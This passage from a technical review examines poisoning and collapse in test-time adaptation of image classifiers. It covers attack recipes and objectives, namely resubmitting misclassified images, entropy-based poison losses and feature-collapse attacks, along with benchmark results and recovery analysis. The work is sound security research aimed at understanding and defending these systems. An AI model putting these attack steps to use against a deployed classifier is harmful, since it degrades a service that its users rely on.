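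In severe cases the two tend to occur together. Lim and colleagues tracked ten randomly selected ImageNet classes while running ETA on a hard CCC run in which all classes were equally common. ETA predicted a variety of classes at first, but the variety then dropped abruptly, and eventually the model predicted none of the ten.

### How a small bias can grow

To study the process mathematically, Hoang and colleagues reduced it to a classifier with two classes, in which each image is a single number. The numbers for class 0 follow a bell curve around μ₀, and those for class 1 follow one around μ₁. The classifier keeps an estimate of each curve's mean and variance, and assigns a number to whichever class makes it more likely. It then updates its estimate m of the mean for the class it has predicted:

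m ← (1 − α)·m + α·(average of the numbers just assigned to that class)

Here α is the update rate. The variance estimates change in a similar way. The classifier never sees a correct label, so this process is a miniature version of self-training.

Hoang and colleagues then introduced a bias by relabelling some class-1 items as class 0. Let ε be the share of items labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. (They call this the false negative rate, a term that usually means the share of class-1 items labelled 0.) Let p₀ and p₁ be the true shares of the two classes. If the classifier makes no mistakes in the opposite direction, the share of all items that it labels 0 is

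p₀ / (1 − ε)

When the classes are equally common, this share is 50% when ε is zero, 62.5% when ε is 0.2 and 83% when ε is 0.4. At 0.5 it reaches 100%, and class 1 has disappeared. In general, the classifier loses class 1 exactly when ε reaches p₁.

The mislabelled items also pull the estimated mean of class 0 towards class 1. Let D be the distance between the true means, and d the expected distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1. Hoang and colleagues prove that in one step d changes by at most

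α·p₀·(D − d/(1 − ε))

so it must shrink whenever ε > 1 − d/D.

At the start, d equals D, so any bias moves the estimate. Once d has shrunk to 80% of D, the estimate moves further only if ε exceeds 0.2. A constant ε of 0.2 would therefore move the estimate a fifth of the way to class 1 and then stop. Collapse requires ε to keep rising. It can rise because each shift in the estimated curves also shifts the boundary, which can cause the classifier to put more class-1 items in class 0.

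The theorem takes the errors as given and describes how the estimate responds, so it doesn't establish that this feedback occurs. It also treats the mislabelled items as typical members of class 1, whereas real mistakes tend to lie near the boundary.

Hoang and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence with a simulation. They drew 6,000 numbers, half from each of two distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1, and fed them to a classifier in batches of ten. At every step they flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels to class 0. The error rate rose, and the classifier merged the two classes into one. The classifier remained stable when they didn't flip any labels.

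The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. The curves for the two classes overlap so much that even the best classifier gets about 16% of the items wrong, but those errors fall equally on both classes, while the flipped labels all favoured class 0. To cause collapse, an attacker therefore needs errors that favour the same class.

### Streams that return to the same conditions

Hoang and colleagues next tested real networks on a stream of images that went through the fifteen corruptions twenty times, at the highest severity. They repeated the corruptions to mimic something like a surveillance camera, which records under the same lighting day after day. They also grouped images by class, so that each batch came mostly from a few classes, as neighbouring video frames might.

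| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, first visit | CIFAR-10-C, 20th visit | ImageNet-C, first visit | ImageNet-C, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| EATA | 81.6 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 99.6 |
| ROID | 72.7 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 99.9 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.2 |

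RoTTA shows the gradual decay most clearly. On CIFAR-10-C, its error began at little more than half the unadapted model's but exceeded it on the seventh visit. TRIBE, which adds the source model to the usual student and teacher, seemed safe on CIFAR-10-C until Hoang and colleagues extended the test to 40 visits and saw it decay. On ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error rose slowly to 85.0% by the eleventh visit and then jumped to 96.5% on the twelfth, the pattern a feedback process would produce.

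PeTTA, the paper's own method, stayed stable on both benchmarks. It measures how far the model's features have moved from those of the source model and adapts more cautiously as the distance grows.

CoTTA and EATA already had error above 80% on their first visit to CIFAR-10-C, so slow drift alone does not explain their high error. Both recompute their statistics from the current batch, and a batch with only a few classes gives poor estimates.

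The collapsed RoTTA model labelled almost every animal as "deer" and vehicles as "airplane". Classes that the source model represented similarly were more likely to merge. The two-class theory predicts this, because classes that are closer together are easier to confuse. An attacker with a copy of the source model could use that similarity to guess which classes are likely to merge.

Grouping the images by class seems to have made a large difference. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* also ran RoTTA through CIFAR-10-C twenty times, from a source model with the same 43.5% error, but mixed the classes evenly. RoTTA's error averaged 17.7%, compared with 51.3% in the grouped stream. The experiments may differ in other ways, but class order is the most obvious difference, and anyone who submits images can choose their order.

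### Reusing the model's mistakes

A year after their theoretical work, Hoang and colleagues turned these ideas into a black-box attack called Reusing Incorrect Predictions:

1. The attacker gathers labelled images that the model is likely to misclassify, such as noisy photographs, and picks one class as the victim.
2. The attacker submits images of that class and compares the answers with the correct labels.
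3. The attacker keeps the images that the model got wrong, without altering them, and submits them again.
4. The model uses its wrong answers as pseudo-labels. Many methods also make randomly altered copies of each image and train the model to give those copies the same wrong label.
5. The copies spread out around the originals, so the boundary moves to take them in and cuts into the victim class. More images of that class now fall on the wrong side, and the attacker adds them to the collection for the next round.

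Suppose the victim class is cats, and the model mistakes some blurry cats for dogs. If the attacker keeps sending those pictures, the model begins to mistake similar cats for dogs. By selecting images, the attacker produces the same one-sided errors as the flipped labels in the simulation. In a new version of that simulation, reused mistakes shifted the boundary but caused total collapse only when the classifier also trained on altered copies.

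Every image in this attack is an ordinary member of its class, so inspecting the images one at a time would not expose it. Hoang and colleagues point out that a legitimate user might trigger the effect by accident. A customer who keeps resubmitting a misclassified picture, hoping for a better answer, would be doing something similar on a small scale.

Hoang and colleagues tested the attack on seven methods for 500 steps, with a batch of 64 images at each step, or 32,000 submissions including repeats. The images had impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, and each of the ten trials used a different victim class. Every 25 steps, they measured the error on each class and averaged it across classes. The figures below are also averaged over the 500 steps and the ten trials, so they understate the final damage where the error was still rising.

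| Class-averaged error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 72.9 | 72.9 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| PeTTA | 33.9 | 47.0 | 36.3 | 46.2 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| RoTTA | 44.9 | 58.7 | 37.5 | 53.5 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| ROID | 28.4 | 37.2 | 28.9 | 47.3 | 70.6 | 75.4 |
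| TRIBE | 45.4 | 55.0 | 36.1 | 56.9 | 77.4 | 79.8 |
| CoTTA | 31.1 | 34.2 | 42.6 | 43.8 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| RMT (another student-teacher method) | 28.7 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 41.6 | 71.8 | 75.0 |
| EATA | 29.5 | 34.9 | 29.3 | 42.5 | 75.7 | 75.7 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the attack raised PeTTA's error by 13 points and CoTTA's by 3, but every method still did better than the unadapted model, which handles impulse noise very badly. On CIFAR-100-C, all seven methods did worse under attack than the unadapted model. On ImageNet-C, only PeTTA and RoTTA did worse, and only slightly. By the accuracy definition of collapse, the attack therefore succeeded fully on CIFAR-100-C, partly on ImageNet-C and not at all on CIFAR-10-C.

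The damage often went beyond the victim class. If PeTTA had completely lost one of the ten CIFAR-10-C classes with no change in the others, its average error would have risen by about 6.6 points, but it rose by twice that. On CIFAR-100-C, losing a single class would add less than one point, yet TRIBE's error rose by almost 21 points.

The reused mistakes may not have caused all of this harm. The attack also fills the stream with images of one class, and grouping images by class can do harm even without an attacker. The comparison runs had no attack, so the results can't separate the effect of the repeated errors from the effect of the unbalanced stream. A fairer control would have sent the model just as many images of the victim class without selecting those it misclassified. The distinction matters less to an operator, because both effects require only ordinary images.

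Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs a labelled collection of images, or must find the model's mistakes by hand, and has to occupy the stream for a long time. The choice of noise mattered less, since snow, motion blur, reduced contrast and JPEG compression caused a similar pattern of collapse in a simple baseline model.

The results also show that a method can be stable on streams nobody controls and still be vulnerable when an attacker selects its mistakes. PeTTA was stable over long streams, but it had one of the largest increases in error under attack on CIFAR-10-C. CoTTA had the smallest increase, although it fell below the unadapted model on CCC. This complicates the idea that an attacker only has to push a model where it already drifts, since the methods that decay fastest on their own should then be the easiest to attack. Hoang and colleagues attribute such differences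 to how each method produces and uses its pseudo-labels.

### An experiment that found no collapse

A recent experiment seems to contradict much of this. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran statistics-only adaptation, TENT and their own version of EATA without resets on a stream of 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C, and found no sign of collapse.

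The stream used six corruptions at the highest severity, in blocks of 32 batches. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between, so accuracy on the same corruption could be compared before and after. When Gaussian noise returned, TENT scored 76.37%, two points more than the first time. Its accuracy on motion blur rose only slightly, from 86.52% to 86.67%. The accuracy of the other two methods didn't change.

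Two of these three results provide little evidence about drift. Statistics-only adaptation learns no weights, so no weight changes can accumulate. EATA was almost inactive. In separate tests on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, its accuracy differed from that of statistics-only adaptation by an average of 0.09 points.

One of EATA's filters probably explains why. It discards an image if its predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions. For a fully confident prediction and an average spread evenly over C classes, the similarity is 1/√C. This is about 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the image passes, but about 0.32 for ten classes, so at this threshold EATA would discard nearly every image in CIFAR-10-C.

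For TENT, the remaining method, the length of the stream probably matters most. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* also tested TENT on CIFAR-10-C, with the same optimiser (Adam) and learning rate (0.001) that Guha Majumdar and Saha used. Over twenty passes through all fifteen corruptions, TENT's accuracy averaged 20.1%, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted model. At 64 images per batch, that experiment took about 47,000 updates, or about 2,350 per pass. Guha Majumdar and Saha's 256 updates cover roughly a ninth of one pass, and they limit their conclusion to that length.

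A short test would be even less informative for methods with a slowly moving teacher. After n updates, the source weights make up a fraction βⁿ of the teacher, where β is the averaging factor. With β = 0.999, a common value, this fraction is 77% after 256 updates, about 10% after one pass through CIFAR-10-C and practically zero after twenty passes. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including any errors they learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* concludes that averaging delays the accumulation of errors but does not stop it.

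Length can't explain every disagreement, however. Press and colleagues ran TENT on 100 million images from CIFAR-10-C, over thirty times as many as in the twenty passes, and it did not collapse. The optimiser may be the reason. Their main experiments used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00025. Gradient descent takes smaller steps as predictions become confident and the gradient shrinks, whereas Adam rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so they can stay large. If Press and colleagues kept their usual settings for CIFAR-10-C, TENT changed the model much more slowly in their experiment.

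Other results confirm that the learning rate can determine the outcome. Over the same twenty passes, CoTTA averaged 56.0% accuracy at its usual learning rate and 10.3%, roughly chance level, at ten times that rate. RoTTA's accuracy fell only from 82.3% to 80.6% at ten times its usual rate, but dropped to 28.9% at fifty times.

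## The case that the danger has been overstated

The most damaging attacks with crafted images have come from experiments that gave the attacker a lot of help. Su and colleagues argue that a real attacker would have much less, so these results may exaggerate the danger. When they modified the earlier attacks to fit what they thought a realistic attacker could do, most adaptation methods barely suffered. They also designed two stronger attacks within the same limits, and these badly damaged some methods but hardly affected others.

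### What a realistic attacker can do

Su and colleagues set three criteria for a realistic attack:

- The attacker may know the model's architecture and original weights, but not its current weights.
- The attacker cannot see other users' images, so it cannot craft poisoned images against them.
- The attack takes place while the model is adapting to other people's images, not before the service opens.

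They add that every image the attacker submits should count towards its budget, including harmless test queries, and that the attacker should not take over the whole stream. Test queries are also less useful against an adapting model than against a frozen one. The usual attacks on an unseen model compare its answers to many versions of an image, but an adapting model changes with each query.

The Distribution Invading Attack fails the first two criteria. Wu and colleagues themselves acknowledged that some users keep their images secret, and suggested that future attackers use pictures from the internet instead.

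Su and colleagues say the attack by Cong and colleagues fails the third criterion, but this is less clear-cut. Cong and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot control when the poisoned images arrive, and whose target model may already have adapted to many other images. Su and colleagues object that, in practice, Cong and colleagues fed the model the poisoned images first and let it adapt to clean ones afterwards. But Cong and colleagues also report a result for a mixed stream, in which poisoning one image in ten lowered a TTT model's accuracy by 6.13 points.

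### Keeping the features ordinary

An attacker who cannot see other users' images could use their own clean images as stand-ins, but Su and colleagues found two problems with this. The poison might work only by distorting the statistics of the shared batch, which would not affect users in other batches. The attacker would also have to use half their submissions for clean images.

They therefore apply the attack objective to the poisoned images themselves and add a penalty that keeps these images' features close to those of the clean originals. Without the penalty, the poisoned images' features lay far from those of benign images, so a wrong answer learned from the poisoned images might not carry over to benign ones.

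To measure the difference, the attacker takes the features that enter each normalisation layer and computes their mean and covariance over all positions in the picture. It does this for the clean image (μ_l, Σ_l) and for the poisoned version (μ̃_l, Σ̃_l), and then chooses pixel changes that minimise

L_atk + (1/L)·Σ_l λ_l·KL(N(μ_l, Σ_l) ‖ N(μ̃_l, Σ̃_l))

Here L_atk is the attack objective, L is the number of layers, and N is a normal distribution with the given mean and covariance. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Each weight λ_l starts at zero and rises over the 40 optimisation steps, fastest in the layers where the features differ most. The penalty leaves out the final features because the attack has to change the prediction.

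Su and colleagues justify this with a result from learning theory. If poisoned and clean images have the same distribution, the average attack loss must be the same on both. Taken literally, the result would rule out the attack, because a model that handles clean images well would handle poisoned ones equally well. In a looser and more plausible version, the early features stay ordinary while the prediction is wrong, so the model learns to link ordinary features with wrong answers.

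The penalty mattered much more for one of their two attack objectives than for the other.

### Two attack objectives

The first objective, the Notch High Entropy attack, is the one described earlier that removes probability from the correct class y and spreads it over all the others. With K classes, it is

L_atk = −(1/(K − 1))·Σ_{k≠y} log p_k

Test-time poisoning is well suited to attacking methods such as TENT and RPL, which learn from every image they receive. Methods that discard uncertain images can filter out much of the poison.

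The second, the Balanced Low Entropy attack, gets past such filters by making the model confident in a wrong answer:

L_atk = −log p_{m(y)}

where m(y) is the wrong class that the attacker has assigned to class y. A simpler attack would maximise the cross-entropy, which means lowering the probability of the correct class by any route. But Su and colleagues found that this tends to push images towards whichever wrong class the model already favours. EATA and ROID give less weight to images that make the predictions too uniform, so they would partly ignore this poison.

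The balanced attack avoids this by assigning each class k a wrong class m(k) that no other class shares. The attacker keeps a running average, C_kq, of the probability that its surrogate gives to class q when the correct class is k. It then chooses the assignment that maximizes the sum of C_{k,m(k)}. If the surrogate mistakes both cats and deer for dogs, only one of them can be assigned to dogs, and the other gets a less likely class. The resulting predictions are confident and varied.

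### Results on CIFAR-10-C

Su and colleagues ran the model through all fifteen corruptions in sequence at the highest severity. In the "uniform" version, they spread batches of poisoned images evenly among the benign ones, and half of all the images were poisoned. Because poisoned and benign images never shared a batch, the poison could not directly distort the statistics of benign batches. For methods that recompute their statistics for each batch, such as TENT, a higher error on benign images therefore points to damaged weights.

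The table compares the adapted versions of the two earlier attacks with the two new ones. The table includes TTAC, which adjusts the network so that its features on test images match those from training, both overall and within each class. The unadapted model's error was 43.81%.

| Benign error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack | Entropy attack of 2023 | Notch High Entropy | Balanced Low Entropy |
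|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72 | 26.04 | 33.78 | 73.86 | 54.07 |
| RPL | 21.00 | 21.87 | 22.36 | 72.40 | 51.99 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 18.94 | 23.37 | 29.73 | 45.20 |
| TTAC | 17.41 | 18.56 | 17.75 | 18.67 | 34.00 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 19.46 | 19.53 | 24.56 | 26.80 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.72 | 16.57 | 17.54 | 18.12 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 17.77 | 18.76 | 17.00 | 19.06 |

The two earlier attacks did little damage except to TENT, though the entropy attack also raised EATA's error by about 5 points. The new attacks were much more harmful and raised the error of TENT, RPL and EATA above that of the unadapted model. The other four methods still had lower error than the unadapted model, so adaptation was worthwhile for them even with half of the images poisoned. CoTTA's error rose by less than 2 points and ROID's by less than 3.

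Su and colleagues got weak results for the Distribution Invading Attack, but they tested a restricted version of it. To fit their criteria, they removed its access to the current weights and to other users' images. They also put the poison in separate batches, which their criteria did not require. The original attack worked almost entirely through shared batch statistics, so separating the batches removed its main route. A service that pools images from many users into one batch would leave that route open.

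The new attacks also had the advantage of a surrogate that the attacker kept up to date, while the earlier attacks used the original model. This advantage explains only part of the gap. When Su and colleagues gave the earlier attacks the updated surrogate and the feature penalty, TENT's error rose from 26.04% to 27.02% under the Distribution Invading Attack and from 33.78% to 38.79% under the entropy attack.

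The feature penalty was responsible for nearly all of the damage from the balanced attack, raising TENT's error from 20.22% to 54.07% and EATA's from 20.16% to 45.20%. It added little to the high-entropy attack against TENT, where the error was 72.77% without it and 73.86% with it, but it raised EATA's error under that attack from 21.93% to 29.73%.

The criteria also don't cover how visible the changes to an image may be. Su and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of its full range, or about 77/255, which is more than twice the limit that Cong and colleagues used. Su and colleagues point out that heavy corruption makes the changes harder to notice. But the high limit and the large share of poisoned images both help the attacker, so the small losses of CoTTA and ROID are more impressive, and the large losses of TENT and EATA are less typical of what a realistic attack would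 cause.

### The simplest attack did the most harm to CoTTA

On ImageNet-C, no attack raised the error of any of the four tested methods above the unadapted model's 82.08%. The high-entropy attack raised TENT's error from 63.49% to 78.03% and SAR's from 61.26% to 72.58%. Both methods lost much, but not all, of the benefit of adapting.

CoTTA did worst against a simple attack that Su and colleagues had included only for comparison, which maximises the cross-entropy. With the original model as the surrogate, it raised CoTTA's error from 63.02% to 68.83%. The balanced attack raised the error to 66.40%. For the high-entropy attack, the paper gives 63.84% in one table and 66.40% in another. When Su and colleagues concentrated the poison in a short period, maximising the cross-entropy raised CoTTA's error from 62.51% to 72.39%. When they spread the poison evenly, it was also the most damaging attack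 on ROID, raising its error from 53.42% to 59.89%.

On CIFAR-10-C, an older attack from research on poisoned training data raised the error to 18.34% for CoTTA and 19.12% for ROID, slightly higher than under either of the new attacks. The older attack pushes every image towards the next class in the list.

These results make it harder to call CoTTA robust. The new objectives exploit weaknesses in entropy-based learning and in filters, whereas CoTTA learns from a slowly changing teacher. Since a general-purpose attack did more harm than the specialised ones, an attack designed for CoTTA might do even more.

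However, an attack that is better at fooling a classifier isn't necessarily better at poisoning it, because a model can misclassify an image without learning anything harmful from it. Su and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks widely used to test frozen models. It left CoTTA's error on ImageNet-C almost unchanged, at 63.03%.

### Baselines that were already failing

On CIFAR-100-C, some methods were unstable before any attack. Without poison, TENT had an error of 60.25% and RPL had an error of 47.12%, both worse than the unadapted model's 46.23%. The other five methods had errors of about 29% to 32%.

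In the experiments that introduced CoTTA, TENT's accuracy declined over this stream without an attack, so its high error was not new. Poison that only made this decline happen earlier would still raise the average error over the stream.

Some attacks made the models more accurate. Pushing every poisoned image towards the next class in the list lowered TENT's error from 60.25% to 33.87% and RPL's from 47.12% to 34.27%. Su and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that the poisoned images received confident predictions. TENT takes very small steps on such images, so the poisoned half of the stream may hardly have changed the model, giving its own errors less chance to build up.

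The unstable methods also distort the averages that Su and colleagues use to compare attacks. Leaving out TENT and RPL changes the picture considerably:

| Attack on CIFAR-100-C | Average change in error, all seven methods (points) | Average change, without TENT and RPL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Notch High Entropy | +15.9 | +7.0 |
| Balanced Low Entropy | +10.9 | +6.6 |
| Entropy attack of 2023 | +9.1 | +2.7 |
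| Distribution Invading Attack | +5.9 | +1.1 |
| Maximising cross-entropy | −1.8 | +2.6 |
| Next class in the list | −4.8 | +1.2 |

The last two attacks seem to improve the models on average, but they slightly harmed the five stable methods. TENT and RPL account for about 69% of the total increase in error under the high-entropy attack. The new attacks still harm the stable methods more than the other attacks do, mainly because SAR's error rose from 31.62% to 56.09% under the high-entropy attack and EATA's rose from 32.20% to 47.30% under the balanced one.

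TENT was already unstable without an attack, so its increase of almost 32 points can't be attributed to poisoning alone. A better test would lower TENT's learning rate until it was stable without an attack, and then add the poison. The CIFAR-10-C results mostly avoid this problem, because every method's error there was well below the unadapted model's before the attack.

### Robust or fragile

In their abstract, Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed". Elsewhere, they write that their attack highlights "the significant adversarial risks that TTA methods face". Their tables support both statements, but for different methods. CoTTA and ROID lost little accuracy on the two CIFAR benchmarks under any of the attacks. TENT, RPL and EATA could perform worse than a model that never adapted, even though the attacker met all three criteria.

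The argument that earlier work exaggerated the danger is also stronger for some assumptions about the attacker than for others. Access to the model's current weights, for example, may add little to an attack. When Su and colleagues gave the balanced attack those weights, TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 54.07% to 56.75%.

Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues questioned a different assumption and reached a similar result in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), presented at the same conference. They objected that the indiscriminate version of the Distribution Invading Attack needs the correct labels of other users' images, which even a malicious insider would not have. They replaced those labels with the model's own predictions and designed a new attack that needs no labels. Each batch held 200 images, 20% of them poisoned, with a perturbation budget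 of 8/255.

| TENT's benign error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Attacker has the current weights | Attacker has only the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.72 | 19.72 |
| Distribution Invading Attack, correct labels | 33.62 | 31.77 |
| Distribution Invading Attack, predicted labels | 20.67 | 20.63 |
| Feature Collapse Attack, no labels | 37.95 | 35.98 |

(The error without an attack matches the figure from Su and colleagues only by coincidence, since the two experiments used different networks and corruption severities.)

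Removing the labels made the older attack almost ineffective, while removing the current weights weakened it by about 2 points. The new Feature Collapse Attack then did more harm than the older one had done with labels. It changes pixels to move the final features of benign images away from the centre of their predicted class and towards the average of the whole batch. It is also designed to make those features change as much as possible during the update, and this part alone raised TENT's error to 33.11%.

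Rifat and colleagues therefore agree that the earlier evidence depended on an unrealistic assumption, but they do not agree that the danger largely disappears without it. Their attack still does not meet Su and colleagues' second criterion, because it uses other users' images. They also measured the damage within the poisoned batch and did not test CoTTA or ROID, so their results do not contradict the small losses Su and colleagues found for those two methods.

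### Later tests of the sturdier methods

Later researchers have adopted some of the criteria. *FedPoisonTTP* describes access to the current weights as unrealistic and uses it only as an upper bound. In its federated experiments, an attacker limited to a surrogate model did less damage but was still effective. Nguyen and Nguyen adopted the same limits on what the attacker can see, but not the separate batches. Neither paper repeats Su and colleagues' main experiment.

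Nguyen and Nguyen tested whether CoTTA resists their trigger attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success rate was about 90% against TENT but only 13.6% against CoTTA. They then blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned images, without tailoring them to CoTTA, and the success rate rose to about 41%. These success rates don't measure benign error, but a small change to the attack removed much of CoTTA's apparent protection.

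The black-box attack by Hoang and colleagues, which resubmits images the model has misclassified, is a harder test of ROID, even though its attacker works under stricter limits than Su and colleagues set. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, it did little harm to CoTTA, as in Su and colleagues' results, but much more to ROID. ROID's resistance to altered images therefore does not extend to ordinary images selected by an attacker.

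## Whether the damage outlasts the attack

Most of the error rates so far come from models that were still receiving poisoned images. Once the attacker stops, the service might return to normal within a few batches, or it might go on misclassifying images until someone replaces the weights. The two best-known statements about recovery conflict. Cong and colleagues call it "inevitable" for the models they attacked, while Hoang and colleagues call a collapsed model "irrecoverable" without a reset.

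### How to measure persistence

Persistence is the gap in accuracy between a poisoned model and an identical unpoisoned one, measured after the poisoning stops. If both models then adapt to the same n benign images, the gap is

G(n) = A_unpoisoned(n) − A_poisoned(n)

where A is accuracy on a separate test set. G(0) is the damage at the moment the attack ends. The damage is temporary if G(n) shrinks to zero as n grows, and persistent if it levels off above zero.

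The poisoned model must be compared with an unpoisoned copy because adapting models change even without an attack. TENT gets worse on CIFAR-100-C without one, so comparing its accuracy before and after an attack would wrongly attribute that decline to the attack. An experiment should report both models' accuracies because the gap between them, G(n), also falls to zero if the unpoisoned copy later collapses, even though the poisoned model never improved.

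Few attack experiments measure this gap. The Distribution Invading Attack and the Feature Collapse Attack were evaluated on benign images in the poisoned batch, so their results don't show whether the damage persists. Su and colleagues put poisoned and benign images in separate batches and showed an effect on later batches, but in their main experiments the poison kept arriving throughout the stream. Hoang and colleagues stopped measuring when their black-box attack ended. Perry's experiment and the main experiments by Cong and colleagues tested the model as soon as the poison stopped, so they measure G(0), the damage at the end of the attack.

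Another result from Su and colleagues hints at longer-lasting damage. When they concentrated the poison in a short period, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's average error on benign CIFAR-10-C images from 19.29% to 74.93% over the whole stream. To produce that average, the damaged model must have classified at least 69% of the benign images, even if it got all of them wrong. If the poison arrived in one short burst, most of those images came after it. But the average does not show when the errors happened, so the model may have recovered slowly or not at all.

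### The recovery experiment

Cong and colleagues did follow their models after the attack. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, fed it poisoned images, then fed it benign ones and measured its accuracy on glass-blurred pictures. The results they describe in most detail are for DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation), which adapts without any gradient step:

1. DUA makes a small batch of altered copies of each incoming image by flipping, cropping and rotating it.
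2. Each normalisation layer computes the mean μ_t and variance σ²_t of its features over these copies.
3. The layer mixes them into its running averages, which it then uses to normalise features.

All learned weights stay fixed. With the settings that Cong and colleagues used, the running mean m changes as follows:

m_t = (1 − w_t)·m_{t−1} + w_t·μ_t

w_t = 0.1·0.94^t + 0.005

The running variance follows the same rule, with w_t again as the weight of a new image.

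The formula also gives the total weight poisoned images still have in the running averages at the end of each experiment. The table lists this calculated weight next to the accuracy Cong and colleagues measured.

| Order of images | Poison's share of the running averages | Accuracy on glass blur |
|---|---|---|
| 50 poisoned, then 500 benign | 6% | 66.60% |
| 500 poisoned, then 500 benign | 8% | 66.17% |
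| 20 poisoned, then 100 benign | 27% | 64.47% |
| 500 benign, then 500 poisoned | 92% | 44.43% |

Using ten times as much poison made almost no difference to accuracy after 500 benign images, when Cong and colleagues describe accuracy as back at its normal level. After only 100 benign images, the poisoned model already did better than the unadapted one, which scored 58.10%. It was still short of 66%, but the poison may not explain the whole shortfall, because the model had also had less chance to adapt to glass blur.

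The second and fourth rows contain equal numbers of poisoned and benign images, but reversing the order changed accuracy by almost 22 points. The effects of poisoned and benign images on DUA fade quickly and at the same rate, so a long history of ordinary use gives it little protection.

### Why DUA recovers

Suppose the first ten images are poisoned. Each leaves a fraction 1 − w_t of the old averages in place. The product of these fractions over the ten images is 0.447, so the averages move about 55% of the way to the poisoned statistics. If the next ten images are benign, they multiply this displacement by 0.638, which leaves the averages about 35% of the way there. Halving the original displacement takes 20 benign images.

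Late in the stream, each image has a weight of only about 0.5%, so ten poisoned images move the averages by about 5%. But a displacement of the same size fades more slowly than it would in a new model. Halving it takes 139 benign images, and about 8% remains after 500 (0.995^500 = 0.082).

These calculations treat the statistics of each kind of image as constant. That is accurate for the first normalisation layer, but the features entering deeper layers depend on how earlier layers normalised them, so the percentages there are approximate.

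In the best-known DUA result, ten poisoned images reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on benign CIFAR-100 images from 76.20% to 41.83%. Cong and colleagues measured this drop immediately after the poisoning, and DUA's update rule implies that much of the damage would fade as more benign images arrived.

### How far the recovery result extends

The benign images in the recovery experiment had the same glass blur as the test images, so they both diluted the poison and prepared the model for the test. Users of a real service might send a mixture of sharp, foggy and noisy pictures. In a separate experiment, Cong and colleagues adapted models to one corruption and tested them on another, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Recovery on a mixed stream could therefore be slower or less complete.

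Cong and colleagues report broadly similar trends for TTT, TENT and RPL. These results matter more than the DUA result because these methods change learned weights and have no built-in rule for forgetting. But the TENT models had not collapsed, so the experiment is evidence only that TENT can recover from moderate damage. After 40 poisoned batches, the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had lost 12.5 points of accuracy on fog and 15.2 on reduced contrast, and it still classified most of those pictures correctly.

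Benign images sent before an attack were less useful to TTT. In one test, 5,000 of them raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

Su and colleagues' objection to sending all the poison first does not apply here, because measuring whether damage persists requires that order. Cong and colleagues leave the study of irreversible damage to future work, but add that even a temporary loss of accuracy could cause a safety incident.

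### The claim that collapse is irrecoverable

Hoang and colleagues make their claim right after defining collapse, and they repeat it at the same point in their paper on the black-box attack. They do not prove it, and they do not test it by ending a disturbance and then sending benign images.

The claim does not follow from the definition either. The definition covers the loss of classes by a step τ but not what happens afterward, so a model that later regained them would still meet the definition.

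The experiments do not settle the question either. In the two-class simulation, Hoang and colleagues flipped labels at every step, so the classifier never had a chance to recover undisturbed. In their tests on real networks, CoTTA and RoTTA did not recover within twenty visits to the same corruptions, but the stream remained grouped by class throughout. This grouping probably helped cause the collapse, so the experiment resembles an attack that never ends.

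Their theory does provide a reason to expect collapse to last. Once the classifier has lost class 1, Hoang and colleagues prove that its estimate for class 0 settles on a bell curve covering all the data, with

mean = p₀μ₀ + p₁μ₁

variance = p₀σ₀² + p₁σ₁² + p₀p₁(μ₀ − μ₁)²

In the simulation, the two classes are equally common, their means are 0 and 2, and both variances are 1. The merged curve therefore has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

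Suppose the label flipping stops at this point. The classifier still assigns every number to class 0, and those numbers average 1, so the update is

m ← (1 − α)·1 + α·1 = 1

The estimate for class 0 does not change, and neither does the estimate for class 1, which changes only when the classifier assigns something to class 1. Benign data therefore keep the classifier collapsed. This argument holds only if the collapse is total. If the classifier still assigns some numbers to class 1, both estimates can change, and recovery remains possible.

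A network trained by TENT can get stuck in a similar way, because a confident wrong answer produces only a small gradient, and that gradient reinforces the error. A poisoned model that still classifies most benign images correctly can recover more easily, because most of its pseudo-labels are right. This could reconcile the two statements, since Cong and colleagues studied models with moderate damage, while Hoang and colleagues were writing about models that had lost whole classes.

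### When benign images can repair the weights

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, put the need for a corrective signal in mathematical form. They study how long a model takes to recover after the images change. Let ψ be the loss that the model can compute without labels, such as entropy, and ℓ its true loss. Their main assumption is

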